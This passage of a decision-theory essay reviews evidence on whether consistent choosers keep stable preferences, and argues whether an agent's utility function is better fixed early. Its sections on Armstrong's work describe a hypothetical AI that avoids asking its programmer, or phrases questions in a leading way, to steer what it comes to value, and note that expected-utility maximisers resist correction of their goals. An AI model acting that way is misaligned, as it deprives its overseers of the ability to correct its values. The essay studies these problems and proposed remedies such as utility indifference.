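Differences in belief are less likely to affect choices in experiments that state the odds, but such experiments have produced contradictory results after disasters. Chuang and Schechter list five papers that found people became more averse to risk after floods, earthquakes and similar events, six that found they became less averse, and two that found no effect or no consistent one. After wars and political violence, three papers found more risk aversion and one found less. Researchers usually have no measurements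 from before the event and struggle to find an unaffected group that was otherwise similar.

A shock can also change someone's choices without changing her utility function. Suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her total wealth, and she can have either 50 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 120. If she already has 10, the certain 50 gives her a utility of 4.09 and the gamble an expected utility of 3.93, so she takes the 50. If she has 200, the figures are 5.52 and 5.56, so she gambles. An experimenter who did not know her wealth would think she had come to like risk.

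In Paraguay, theft, illness and changes in income had no detectable effect on people's answers about risk. Chuang and Schechter found weak evidence that villagers who had been luckier when betting on a die in 2002 chose more risky options in 2007, about 0.2 more out of five for each extra point on the die. Their luck did not affect risky decisions outside the experiments, such as how many different crops they planted. The lucky villagers may just have expected to be lucky again in games with the same researchers.

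### Do consistent choosers keep their preferences longer?

The standard way for economists to test whether a person's choices fit a utility function is to have her divide a budget between goods at many different prices and look for contradictions. Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four oranges, although four apples and two oranges would have cost only £8. The prices then swap, and she spends £10 on four apples and two oranges, although her first basket would now have cost £8. She chose the more expensive basket both times, so no utility function that always favours having more of both goods fits the two choices.

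A common index scores consistency by how much of her budget such choices waste. Her score is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we suppose she was willing to waste a fifth of her money. Someone whose choices never contradict each other scores 1.

If consistent people keep their preferences longer, consistency must itself be a lasting trait. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using data from over 1,600 people. In one of their experiments, 148 people made 40 decisions about dividing money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates, then repeated the task. The reliability of the consistency index was between 0.43 and 0.52 across three formats of the task, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from lasting differences between people. In five datasets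 from earlier research, it was between 0.18 and 0.50.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute these low figures mainly to how similar people are, and less to measurement error. Nearly everyone was far more consistent than someone choosing at random would be. Even a carefully marked exam will not rank students reliably if almost all of them score between 95 and 100. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) followed 938 supermarket customers between 2018 and 2021 and also found generally low correlations between their consistency scores in different periods. So it is hard to identify people who choose consistently year after year, let alone compare the stability of their preferences with everyone else's.

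Few studies have directly tested whether consistent choosers have more stable preferences, which requires measuring how well people's choices fit a utility function and then retesting the same people's preferences. Chuang and Schechter's data from Paraguay allow a crude version of this test. In one question, people chose between 50,000 guaranies for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble always pays at least as much, but 19% of people in 2007 and 27% in 2009 turned it down, even after a second explanation. When Chuang and Schechter left these people out, the retest correlations for risk were no higher.

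This result is only weak evidence against the link, because the test could easily have missed it. If people who did not understand the question picked at random, half of them would have picked the gamble, which was the right answer, and stayed in the sample. In 2009, 27% picked the wrong answer, so another 27% may have picked the right one by luck. They would make up 37% of the people who remained.

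*Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) provides better evidence on whether preferences that depart from the standard theory are unstable. Stango and Zinman questioned 845 American adults in 2014 and again three years later. They measured 25 biases, by which they mean departures from standard assumptions about preferences, beliefs or problem-solving. These included putting extra weight on immediate rewards, as the agent that values delayed payments at x/(1 + t) does, and an extra liking for certainty, as in Allais's puzzle.

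On average, 43% of people showed a given bias in the first survey and 42% in the second. These were mostly the same people, since 73% of individual classifications stayed the same. If chance alone had determined who showed each bias in the second survey, about 51% would have stayed the same, or somewhat more because some biases are much more common than others. The average retest correlation was 0.33, close to those for patience (about 0.30) and risk aversion (about 0.40).

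Stango and Zinman then corrected for random error by predicting each of a person's biases from their other biases. Errors on different questions should be unrelated, so the prediction contains less of the error. The correction raised the average correlation from 0.33 to about 0.80. It could mislead if people were inattentive throughout a survey, because their errors would then be related, but Stango and Zinman argue that related errors would probably lower the corrected figure.

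The average covers mistaken beliefs as well as unusual preferences, and before the correction the unusual preferences were substantially less stable. Still, the share of biased people barely changed over three years. If violating the standard theory put people under strong pressure to change, we would expect many to have lost their biases in that time. The study does not show what happens to people who repeatedly lose money because of a bias and notice it, which is the case Armstrong's argument concerns.

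Careful respondents' preferences were not noticeably more stable either. When Stango and Zinman restricted the sample by effort, response quality, cognitive skill and conscientiousness, the uncorrected correlations changed little. However, someone can answer carefully and still have cyclic preferences.

### What an error rate of 10% does

Even a strong correlation between inconsistency and instability would be hard to interpret, because random mistakes produce both. Suppose someone ranks three options and never changes her mind. An experimenter asks her which option she prefers in each pair, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

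Her answers form a cycle if she gets only the comparison of A and C wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. They form the opposite cycle if she gets only that comparison right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. So she appears to have cyclic preferences 9% of the time. If the experimenter asks again a year later, her two answers about a given pair differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time.

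If the error rate is e, the chance of an apparent cycle is e(1 − e), and the share of pairs that appear to change is 2e(1 − e).

| Error rate | Chance of an apparent cycle | Pairs that appear to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 16% | 32% |
| 30% | 21% | 42% |

The last column is always double the one before it. If people differed only in how often they made mistakes, plotting their apparent instability against their apparent inconsistency would give a straight line, even though everyone had a fixed utility function.

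The link between consistency and stability appears even if everyone is equally error-prone. Suppose a large group of people all rank A over B over C and have an error rate of 10%, and we divide them by whether their first answers formed a cycle. Those with cycles will appear to change 39% of their preferences by the second date, compared with 16% for the rest, because they made more mistakes the first time and mostly gave their usual answers the second time.

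Someone with a real cycle and the same error rate would appear to change 18% of her preferences, just as someone with a ranking would. Tests with more options also produce more false cycles. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, so someone with a ranking of all ten and a 10% error rate would show about 11 false cycles on average.

To remove the problem, an experimenter has to ask every question several times within each session, far enough apart that people do not remember their answers. If she asks about each pair five times and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result falls from 10% to just under 1%, and so does the chance of an apparent cycle. The repeats also show how often people contradict themselves within an hour, when their preferences have hardly had time to drift.

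Let w be the share of repeated answers that differ within a session, and b the share that differ between sessions. If the error rate is the same for every pair and on both dates, the share of preferences that have really reversed is

(b − w)/(1 − 2w).

If people make errors in 10% of their choices, they will answer a repeated question differently 18% of the time within a session (w). If the rate between sessions (b) is also 18%, their preferences haven't changed. If b is 25%, about 11% of the preferences have reversed. If people remember their earlier answers, w will be too low, which makes drift look more common than it is. Errors are also more likely when two options are nearly equal, so a real experiment would need separate estimates for easy and hard pairs.

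The experimenter should use one session to identify people with cyclic preferences and two later sessions to measure drift, so that the same mistaken choice isn't counted as evidence of both. To test whether the order of offers causes the drift, she would also have to randomly assign people to different orders between the sessions.

People can repeatedly give cyclic answers even if their preferences are transitive at every moment, because those preferences may vary. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues argued in 2011 that the data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices are compatible with this explanation. Suppose that someone ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her most common answers therefore form a cycle,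 even though each of her rankings is transitive.

We can sometimes rule out this explanation by adding up the rates at which she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so no mixture of rankings can give a total above 2. A person with a fixed cycle and a 10% error rate would have a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. With an error rate above one third, the total would fall below 2 and this test could not detect the cycle.

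This explanation makes the person's preferences transitive by supposing that they change from one question to the next. She would then be consistent at each moment but much less stable over time than someone with a fixed cycle.

### The same test on language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a language model's choices across many scenarios to test whether a single, internally consistent utility function can describe its stated preferences. It reports that the fit improves as models become more capable, and warns that training a model to behave differently may not change its underlying values.

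This finding comes from comparing different models, so it does not show whether any one model's preferences last. Repeating the same test later is uninformative if the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) have not changed. Given the same prompt and settings, the model will have essentially the same chances of each answer next year as today, whether or not a utility function describes its answers. They can drift only if the text before the question changes or the developers train the model further.

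A separate problem is the tendency to pick whichever option the prompt lists first. It distorted some early results of Thornley's shutdown training, and it can also go unnoticed when an experimenter fits a utility function. Suppose that a model picks the first option 40% of the time regardless of what it is, and otherwise follows a fixed ranking. It chooses the better option every time when that option comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who averages the two orders will find that the model chooses the better option 80% of the time in every pair, and will recover the ranking perfectly. A model that always picked the first option would average 50% on every pair, which fits a utility function that assigns every option the same utility.

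A good fit is therefore compatible with answers that depend heavily on the order of the list. That order dependence may be only a habit of reading, and it differs from the kind in which earlier offers change what an agent later prefers. To look for the second kind, an experimenter could offer a model the same trades in different orders within one conversation, then ask it about every pair. Language models suit this design better than people because the experimenter can start each run with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier runs, and repeat the experiment until random error hardly matters. She could then check whether the models that best fit a utility function also have the preferences that depend least on the order of the trades.

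## Whether to fix a utility function early

Experiments have not yet shown whether consistent choosers keep their preferences longer, so the case for giving an agent a utility function early rests mostly on argument. Fixing a function early means committing to one ranking of outcomes, and of gambles over them, before the agent faces the choices, and never changing it afterwards. The agent can still learn which options lead to which outcomes. The alternative is to leave conflicts and gaps in its preferences until a choice forces the agent to deal with them.

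### Accidents, late repairs and control over the offers

If nobody chooses a utility function for an agent early, accidents of its history may determine which one it ends up with. Armstrong's unlosing agent, which avoids pointless losses by standing by its past choices, ended up with a different favourite city for each starting city. Suppose a firm runs 300 copies of that agent and starts 100 each in San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. After two rides each, a third of the copies prefer each city, and they may start using the firm's money to work against each other. If the firm had picked a ranking first, all 300 would prefer the same city.

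But the original preferences put no city above both of the others, so no copy has missed its favourite. The accident does harm only if some results are better by a standard that the agent or its owner accepts, or if several agents have to cooperate. The firm could also help the copies cooperate by giving them one shared record of past choices.

Waiting can also cost money. The agent that paid $2 for two pointless switches could have avoided that loss by breaking its cycle before the random draw. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, adds that someone who plans to avoid money pumps as they arise has to keep track of every offer. If she forgets that she could have kept Apartment A for free, she may pay a $25 fee to get it back, which could not happen if she had a stable ranking.

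Settling a conflict early takes effort, though, and many conflicts never matter. If settling one in advance takes 3 units of effort, and leaving it unsettled would take 20 units if it ever came up, early settlement is worthwhile only when the chance of its coming up is above 15%. Thoma also points out that a stable ranking can be needlessly restrictive. Suppose the self-torturer, who gets $10,000 for each small increase in pain, settles on a ranking that makes him stop at setting 300. If someone later offers him a single move from 300 to 301, with no further offers, he must refuse under the same ranking, even though he has good reason to take the money.

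A more serious worry is that whoever controls the order of the offers has some control over the result. If the taxi driver owns a hotel in Oakland, he can offer Oakland last, and the unlosing agent will then settle there and refuse to leave. How much control he has depends on how much the agent's preferences conflict. If a shopkeeper has to offer an orange, a sound apple and a bruised apple to the agent that cannot compare apples with oranges, he can decide whether it ends up with the orange or the sound apple, but he cannot make it end up with the bruised one.

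Fixing a function takes this power away from the driver, but anyone who bribes the designer on the day she chooses the function controls every later choice, not just the choice of city. Fixing it early therefore protects the agent only if that day is better guarded than the days that follow. A simpler defence against the driver is for the agent to ask for the offers in random order. Chance still decides where the agent ends up, but nobody controls the result.

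### Cake or death

An agent that is still learning its values may also control what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns what to value by asking people. The agent's present values can give it a reason to influence the answers. It could ask when people are tired, phrase the question in a leading way, or not ask at all.

His example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if it should value cakes, and each death is worth 1 if it should value deaths. The agent can first ask its programmer which is right, and the answer will settle the matter.

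Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The same reasoning leads an expected-utility maximiser to protect its goals.

The agent can avoid this mistake if it judges each possible future by the values it would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death", an average of 2, so the agent asks. But the problem returns if the agent can predict the answer.

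| How the agent judges the future | What it expects to hear | What it can make | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its present values | Either answer | 1 cake or 3 deaths | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it would then hold | Either answer | 1 cake or 3 deaths | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it would then hold | "Cake" | 1 cake or 3 deaths | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it would then hold | "Cake" | 3 cakes or 1 death | 3 | 1.5 |

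In the third row, deaths are easier to produce than cakes, so the agent avoids the question because it would rather not come to care only about cakes. In the fourth row, cakes are easier to produce, so the agent would give up something of value for the chance to ask.

Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the probability an agent expects to later assign to a given utility function being right. The same holds for ordinary beliefs. A doctor who knows that tomorrow's test will convince her that a patient is ill should already be convinced today. Likewise, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" should already value only cakes. It will then bake one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

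That requirement does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent can produce either three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, or one of the harder, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to produce three of the easier thing, which it values at 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder thing is the right one, it will produce only one, worth 1, so it has a reason to avoid hearing this. The news still meets the requirement, because it leaves cakes and deaths equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore extends the requirement to hold conditional on any fact, such as "cakes are easier". He does not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger version, and he says it may be too strict to be useful.

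He does describe an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem in another way. It maximises a function u until it receives a signal to change to another function, v. There is a tiny chance that the signal fails permanently, in which case the agent keeps u. If the signal arrives, the agent's new utility function is

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change) + C,

where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 12 by the standard of u if it never changes, and 7 by the standard of v if it does. With C at 0, its new function is v − 7 + 12, which has an expected value of 12. The change therefore brings it no gain or loss. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the signal and of v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

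This indifference has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to look after the equipment that delivers the signal, and it may build other agents that ignore the signal. It will also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. The design also does nothing to ensure that the agent ends up with good values.

Even so, the example supports early fixing less than it seems to. The agent that avoids the question is already an expected-utility maximiser, so having a utility function doesn't prevent steering. Fixing its present values would only make its refusal to learn permanent. The example also shows that an agent's values can respond to evidence without depending on the order in which it arrives, because an agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule ends up with the same probabilities whatever order the same answers come in.

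### Stability as a reason for having a utility function

The usual argument for fixing a utility function early is that it will make an agent's preferences stable, but Thoma argues that only agents who already want to be stable have a good reason to follow the axioms.

Thoma writes about instrumental rationality, or taking the best means to one's ends. Decision theorists usually treat an agent's preferences between whole outcomes as its ends. Thoma argues that, by this standard, the money pump fails as an argument against cyclic preferences. She thinks it appeals to us because we have more basic desires in mind, such as wanting more money or less pain. Someone who pays to return to where they started has clearly served their desire for money badly.

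But basic desires rarely single out one ranking of outcomes. Decision scientists have many methods for combining several criteria into one ranking, such as adding weighted scores, multiplying them, or measuring how far each option falls short of a set of goals. There is no consensus on which method is best, and different methods may rank the same options differently. If a person's desires fit several rankings equally well, she can switch between them without misrepresenting what she wants.

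Thoma shows how someone can then lose money. Suppose a woman is choosing between three apartments and at first ranks C above B above A. She gives up A for B, and then B for C. By the time the agency offers to let her return to A for a fee, she has a different ranking that her desires support equally well: A first, then A with the fee, then C, then B. She pays the fee and ends up back at A with less money. Her preferences were transitive at every moment, but she made the same choices as someone with fixed cyclic preferences.

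A ranking therefore protects her from the pump only if she sticks to it. She could also avoid the pump without a ranking if her cyclic preferences changed at the right moment. The self-torturer could come to prefer setting 300 to 301 when he reaches 300, while still preferring 302 to 300, 1,000 to 302, and 1 to 1,000. He would then stop in time, even though his preferences would still be cyclic. Thoma thinks these new preferences may reflect his desires more accurately than a complete ranking would, because they differ so little from his original ones.

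An agent can thus escape exploitation with stable preferences that contain no cycle, or with cyclic preferences that are unstable in the right way. The requirement to take the best means to one's ends doesn't settle which to have. Thoma argues that a desire for steady dispositions to choose can settle it. An agent with this desire has a reason to keep whichever ranking it adopts first, and that ranking may from then on be the only one that fits everything it wants. She argues that independence, too, is required only of agents who want their choices to be steady.

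Thoma reaches this conclusion by treating a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another when only those two are available. If preferences are judgements, as in the rest of this discussion, the self-torturer can keep his original judgement and choose against it. This gives him another way to avoid the loss without a utility function, so it does not support the usual argument.

Thoma thinks stability is a reason to have a utility function only for agents who want stability. She considers this desire not strange or uncommon, since it amounts to wanting a settled way to trade off one's other desires. But instrumental rationality doesn't require any particular desires, so an agent makes no mistake if it doesn't mind changing its dispositions and avoids pointless losses in some other way.

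An agent may also want some of its preferences to be steadier than others. A student may want her preference for medicine over law to last through medical school and not care whether her taste in music lasts the week. She has a reason to settle the preferences her long projects depend on, but much less reason to adopt a complete utility function. The people who rely on an agent may want it to be steadier than it wants to be. For example, a firm with 300 copies of the unlosing agent may have a reason to fix how the copies rank their options, even if the copies have no reason to do so themselves.

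### Whether a chosen function is less arbitrary

Armstrong denies that choosing a utility function in advance avoids the arbitrariness of letting events determine one. He grants that it seems ridiculous to let a starting city determine where an agent wants to live. But if the agent's preferences are circular, its designer has to break the circle using something outside those preferences, such as her mood that day or which features of the three cities came to mind first. He sees no reason to think these are better guides than the agent's location.

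Someone might object that an unlosing agent would have had different preferences in a different world, while an expected-utility maximiser would have had the same ones. Armstrong replies that the maximiser's utility function also depends on contingent facts about its designer. He then considers a more formal version of the objection, in which changing the same irrelevant detail in two possible worlds, A and B, gives A′ and B′. A maximiser that prefers A to B will also prefer A′ to B′, but an unlosing agent's preference could reverse. Armstrong answers that people, not the worlds themselves, determine which details are irrelevant.

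For example, suppose the only difference between the two pairs of worlds is whether a taxi driver mentioned San Jose before Oakland. Most people would call this irrelevant, but a woman who met her husband because of that remark might not. If she cares about how they met, a utility function can legitimately treat the worlds differently.

Armstrong is right that people have to decide which details count, but it doesn't follow that every decision is equally good. The rule adopted earlier, that a detail belongs in the outcome only if someone can name it beforehand and check for it separately, is also a human convention, but it lets us ask the agent, or the person it works for, whether she minds which city the driver mentions first. If she says she doesn't, a preference that reverses with the driver's remark is arbitrary by her own standard. A designer can also think about all three cities before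 choosing, or consult the people who will live with the result, while a taxi driver's route reflects none of that. Without such information, the designer's choice is as arbitrary as Armstrong claims.

Armstrong thinks the more practical difference is when the work gets done. A designer can work out a perfect utility function at the start, or spread the effort over time by giving the agent flawed preferences to repair as it goes along. The more complicated the perfect function would be, the more attractive the second option becomes. He suspects that philosophers and mathematicians like expected-utility maximisers because everything is solved ahead of time, and that engineers might prefer the unlosing agent.

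Fixing a utility function at the start can take a lot of effort because the function has to give acceptable answers in situations its designer never imagined. Armstrong's example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill N people, where N is unimaginably large. If an agent values lives without limit and thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is above 1/N, it expects to save more than one life by paying, however absurd the story. An agent that has not yet fixed its function could refuse if it expected only a few thousand such threats. It could plan to pay if it expected something like N independent ones, because the average result would then be predictable. A commenter objects that the threats would not be independent, because an agent that has misjudged the odds of magic powers will make the same mistake every time.

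A designer could avoid the problem by giving the function an upper limit, as several commenters recommend. One suggests 1 − e^(−n/k), which always rises with n but never reaches 1. But if n is the number of people alive and k is one billion, a civilisation of 40 billion would be willing to lose 20 billion people to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of near-total extinction. Losing them lowers the function by only about 0.000000002, while removing the risk raises its expected value by about 0.00001. If the function counted every life equally, the civilisation would accept at most 400,000 deaths. A designer who fixed the limited function to deal with muggers might not discover this until much later.

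### Keeping options open and letting values change

Delay also has value if the agent will know more about its tastes later. The economist David Kreps formalized this idea in 1979 using preferences over menus, where an agent first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. Someone with a fixed and known utility function values a menu only for its best item, since that is the one she will choose. But a person who isn't sure what she will feel like may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them.

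Under Kreps's axioms, such an agent acts as if it had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu M at

V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s),

where u(x, s) is the value of item x given taste s, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. Suppose fish is worth 10 under one taste and 2 under the other, while steak is worth 2 and 9. The menu with only fish is worth 12, the menu with only steak is worth 11, and the menu with both is worth 19. Someone who commits to fish today gives up 7.

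The agent in Kreps's model has a complete and transitive ranking of menus, and its choice from a menu depends on its taste, not on the order of the items. His result therefore supports delaying commitment, but not making choices depend on order. It also assumes that the agent trusts its later tastes, whereas an agent that expects to be tempted may prefer a shorter menu.

In *Let Values Drift* (2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley goes further and questions whether anyone should resist a change of values. He argues that people don't own their values. A person "has" the value of altruism when her brain keeps judging altruistic actions to be good, which makes her likely to repeat them. If her circumstances change, those judgements may change too, and he suspects that the wish to prevent this is mostly attachment to present values and fear of change. He also thinks that changes usually reflect new evidence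 and more time to reflect. For example, some people worry that members of the effective altruism movement, who use evidence to try to do as much good as they can, will lose their commitment as they age. Worley would let this happen, and he says we would object if racists arranged incentives to keep people racist despite the evidence.

A commenter replies that Worley's argument would count against protecting any value, since every value has causes that could have turned out differently. Another commenter distinguishes between a person who changes her mind because of a good argument and one whose brain is altered by a cosmic ray. The argument may bring her closer to what she would value after full reflection, but the cosmic ray has no tendency to do so. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Worley's best cases are changes that come from learning, and some of these are not drift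 in the sense used here. His argument is weaker for changes caused by the order of a few offers, because that order gives a person no evidence about what to value.

Other commenters think the risk depends on whose values are changing. One points out that ordinary people's future values matter less because they don't control the world, whereas an AI system might greatly influence the future. Another says that human values change in human ways, while an AI's could change in any direction. A designer who lets an AI's values change has to get them right repeatedly rather than just once. Worley accepts that staying close to current human values may be safer, but he worries that designers who misunderstand what values are could fix the wrong thing.

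A fixed utility function can also allow for some change in what a person chooses. If someone has always liked variety, her preferences have not drifted when she eats apples all week and wants oranges at the weekend. Her function only has to include what she has recently eaten, which she can name and check in advance.

### By whose standard is drift bad?

An expected-utility maximiser has reason to resist changes to almost any utility function it has, even a bad one, so this reason does not show that the function is worth keeping. After a change, the agent may judge by its new function and be glad that it changed.

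In 2006 the philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed people whose choices will shape their preferences. In one of his cases, a person considering marriage knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. In the opposite case, she will prefer whichever life she chooses. The following numbers illustrate both cases.

| Case | Married life, judged while married | Single life, judged while married | Married life, judged while single | Single life, judged while single |
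|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the life she chose | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Prefers the life she gave up | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

If she will prefer whichever life she chose, she will approve of either choice, so her later preferences give her no basis for choosing. If she will prefer the life she gave up, she will disapprove of either choice. Bykvist answers that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it matter. We then compare 8 with 6 in the first case and 5 with 4 in the second, so she should marry in both. This requires comparing how strongly she would feel as a married person with how strongly she would feel as a single person, which is difficult if each utility scale has its own zero and unit.

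Other philosophers propose different standards. Yoaav Isaacs holds that an agent should maximise expected utility by its present beliefs and utilities. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests asking which preferences the person would prefer to have, though those higher-order preferences may also change. Richard Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of past, present and future utilities, with more weight given to the selves most closely connected to the present one.

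Isaacs and Pettigrew both assume in their answers that the agent has present utilities, which an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't have. In any of the three cities, it would prefer to be in another one, so it is much like the person who always prefers the life she gave up, even though its preferences never change. An unlosing agent that revises its preferences to match its record ends up like the person who prefers the life she chose. It approves of the city it has settled in, and would have approved of either of the others if it had settled there.

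Fixing any of the three rankings early would have the same effect. That is an advantage over permanent dissatisfaction, but it gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another, or to fix one today rather than next month. To say that drift has made things worse, we need a standard that doesn't depend on the preferences the agent ends up with. That standard could be the wishes of the person the agent works for, or the basic desires that Thoma uses.

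### A guess now or an answer later

Suppose such a standard exists and one of two utility functions is right by it. An agent acting on the right function produces 10 units of value per period for ten periods, and an agent acting on the wrong one produces nothing. The designer's best guess is right with probability 0.6. If she fixes that function now, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60.

She could instead leave the agent idle for two periods, which leaves eight. If evidence then reveals the right function, the agent produces 80. If accident picks one of the two functions with equal probability, its expected production is 40. Let a be the probability that accident decides. Waiting is worth

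80(1 − a) + 40a = 80 − 40a,

which is more than 60 when a is below 1/2. Waiting is therefore better if evidence decides more often than accident does.

The threshold changes with the quality of the guess and the length of the delay.

| Chance that the guess is right | Idle periods | Waiting is better if accident decides less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% of the time |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50% of the time |
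| 0.6 | 3 | 29% of the time |
| 0.7 | 2 | 25% of the time |
| 0.8 | 2 | Never better |

If a manipulator with an interest in the result replaces chance and always picks the wrong function, waiting two periods is worth only 80(1 − a), so waiting is better only if a is below 1/4. The risk that someone controls the offers is therefore a stronger reason to fix the function early than the risk of accidents.

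The designer could also let the agent act on her best guess from the start and change the function if evidence arrives. The first two periods then produce 12 on average. The remaining eight produce 80 if evidence arrives, and 48 if it doesn't and the agent keeps the guess. If *a* is now the probability that no evidence arrives, the expected total is 92 − 32*a*, which is at least 60 and equals 60 only if evidence is certain not to come.

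In this model, a provisional function is at least as good as a permanent one, but only if the agent accepts the correction. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has a reason to resist it, which Armstrong's indifferent agent is meant to remove. The early mistakes must also be reversible. If two periods under the wrong function would ruin the other eight, acting on the guess at once produces 100 when the guess is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 60. The designer would then do better to leave the agent idle for two periods and use her guess only if no evidence comes, as long as the chance of getting no evidence is below 62.5%.
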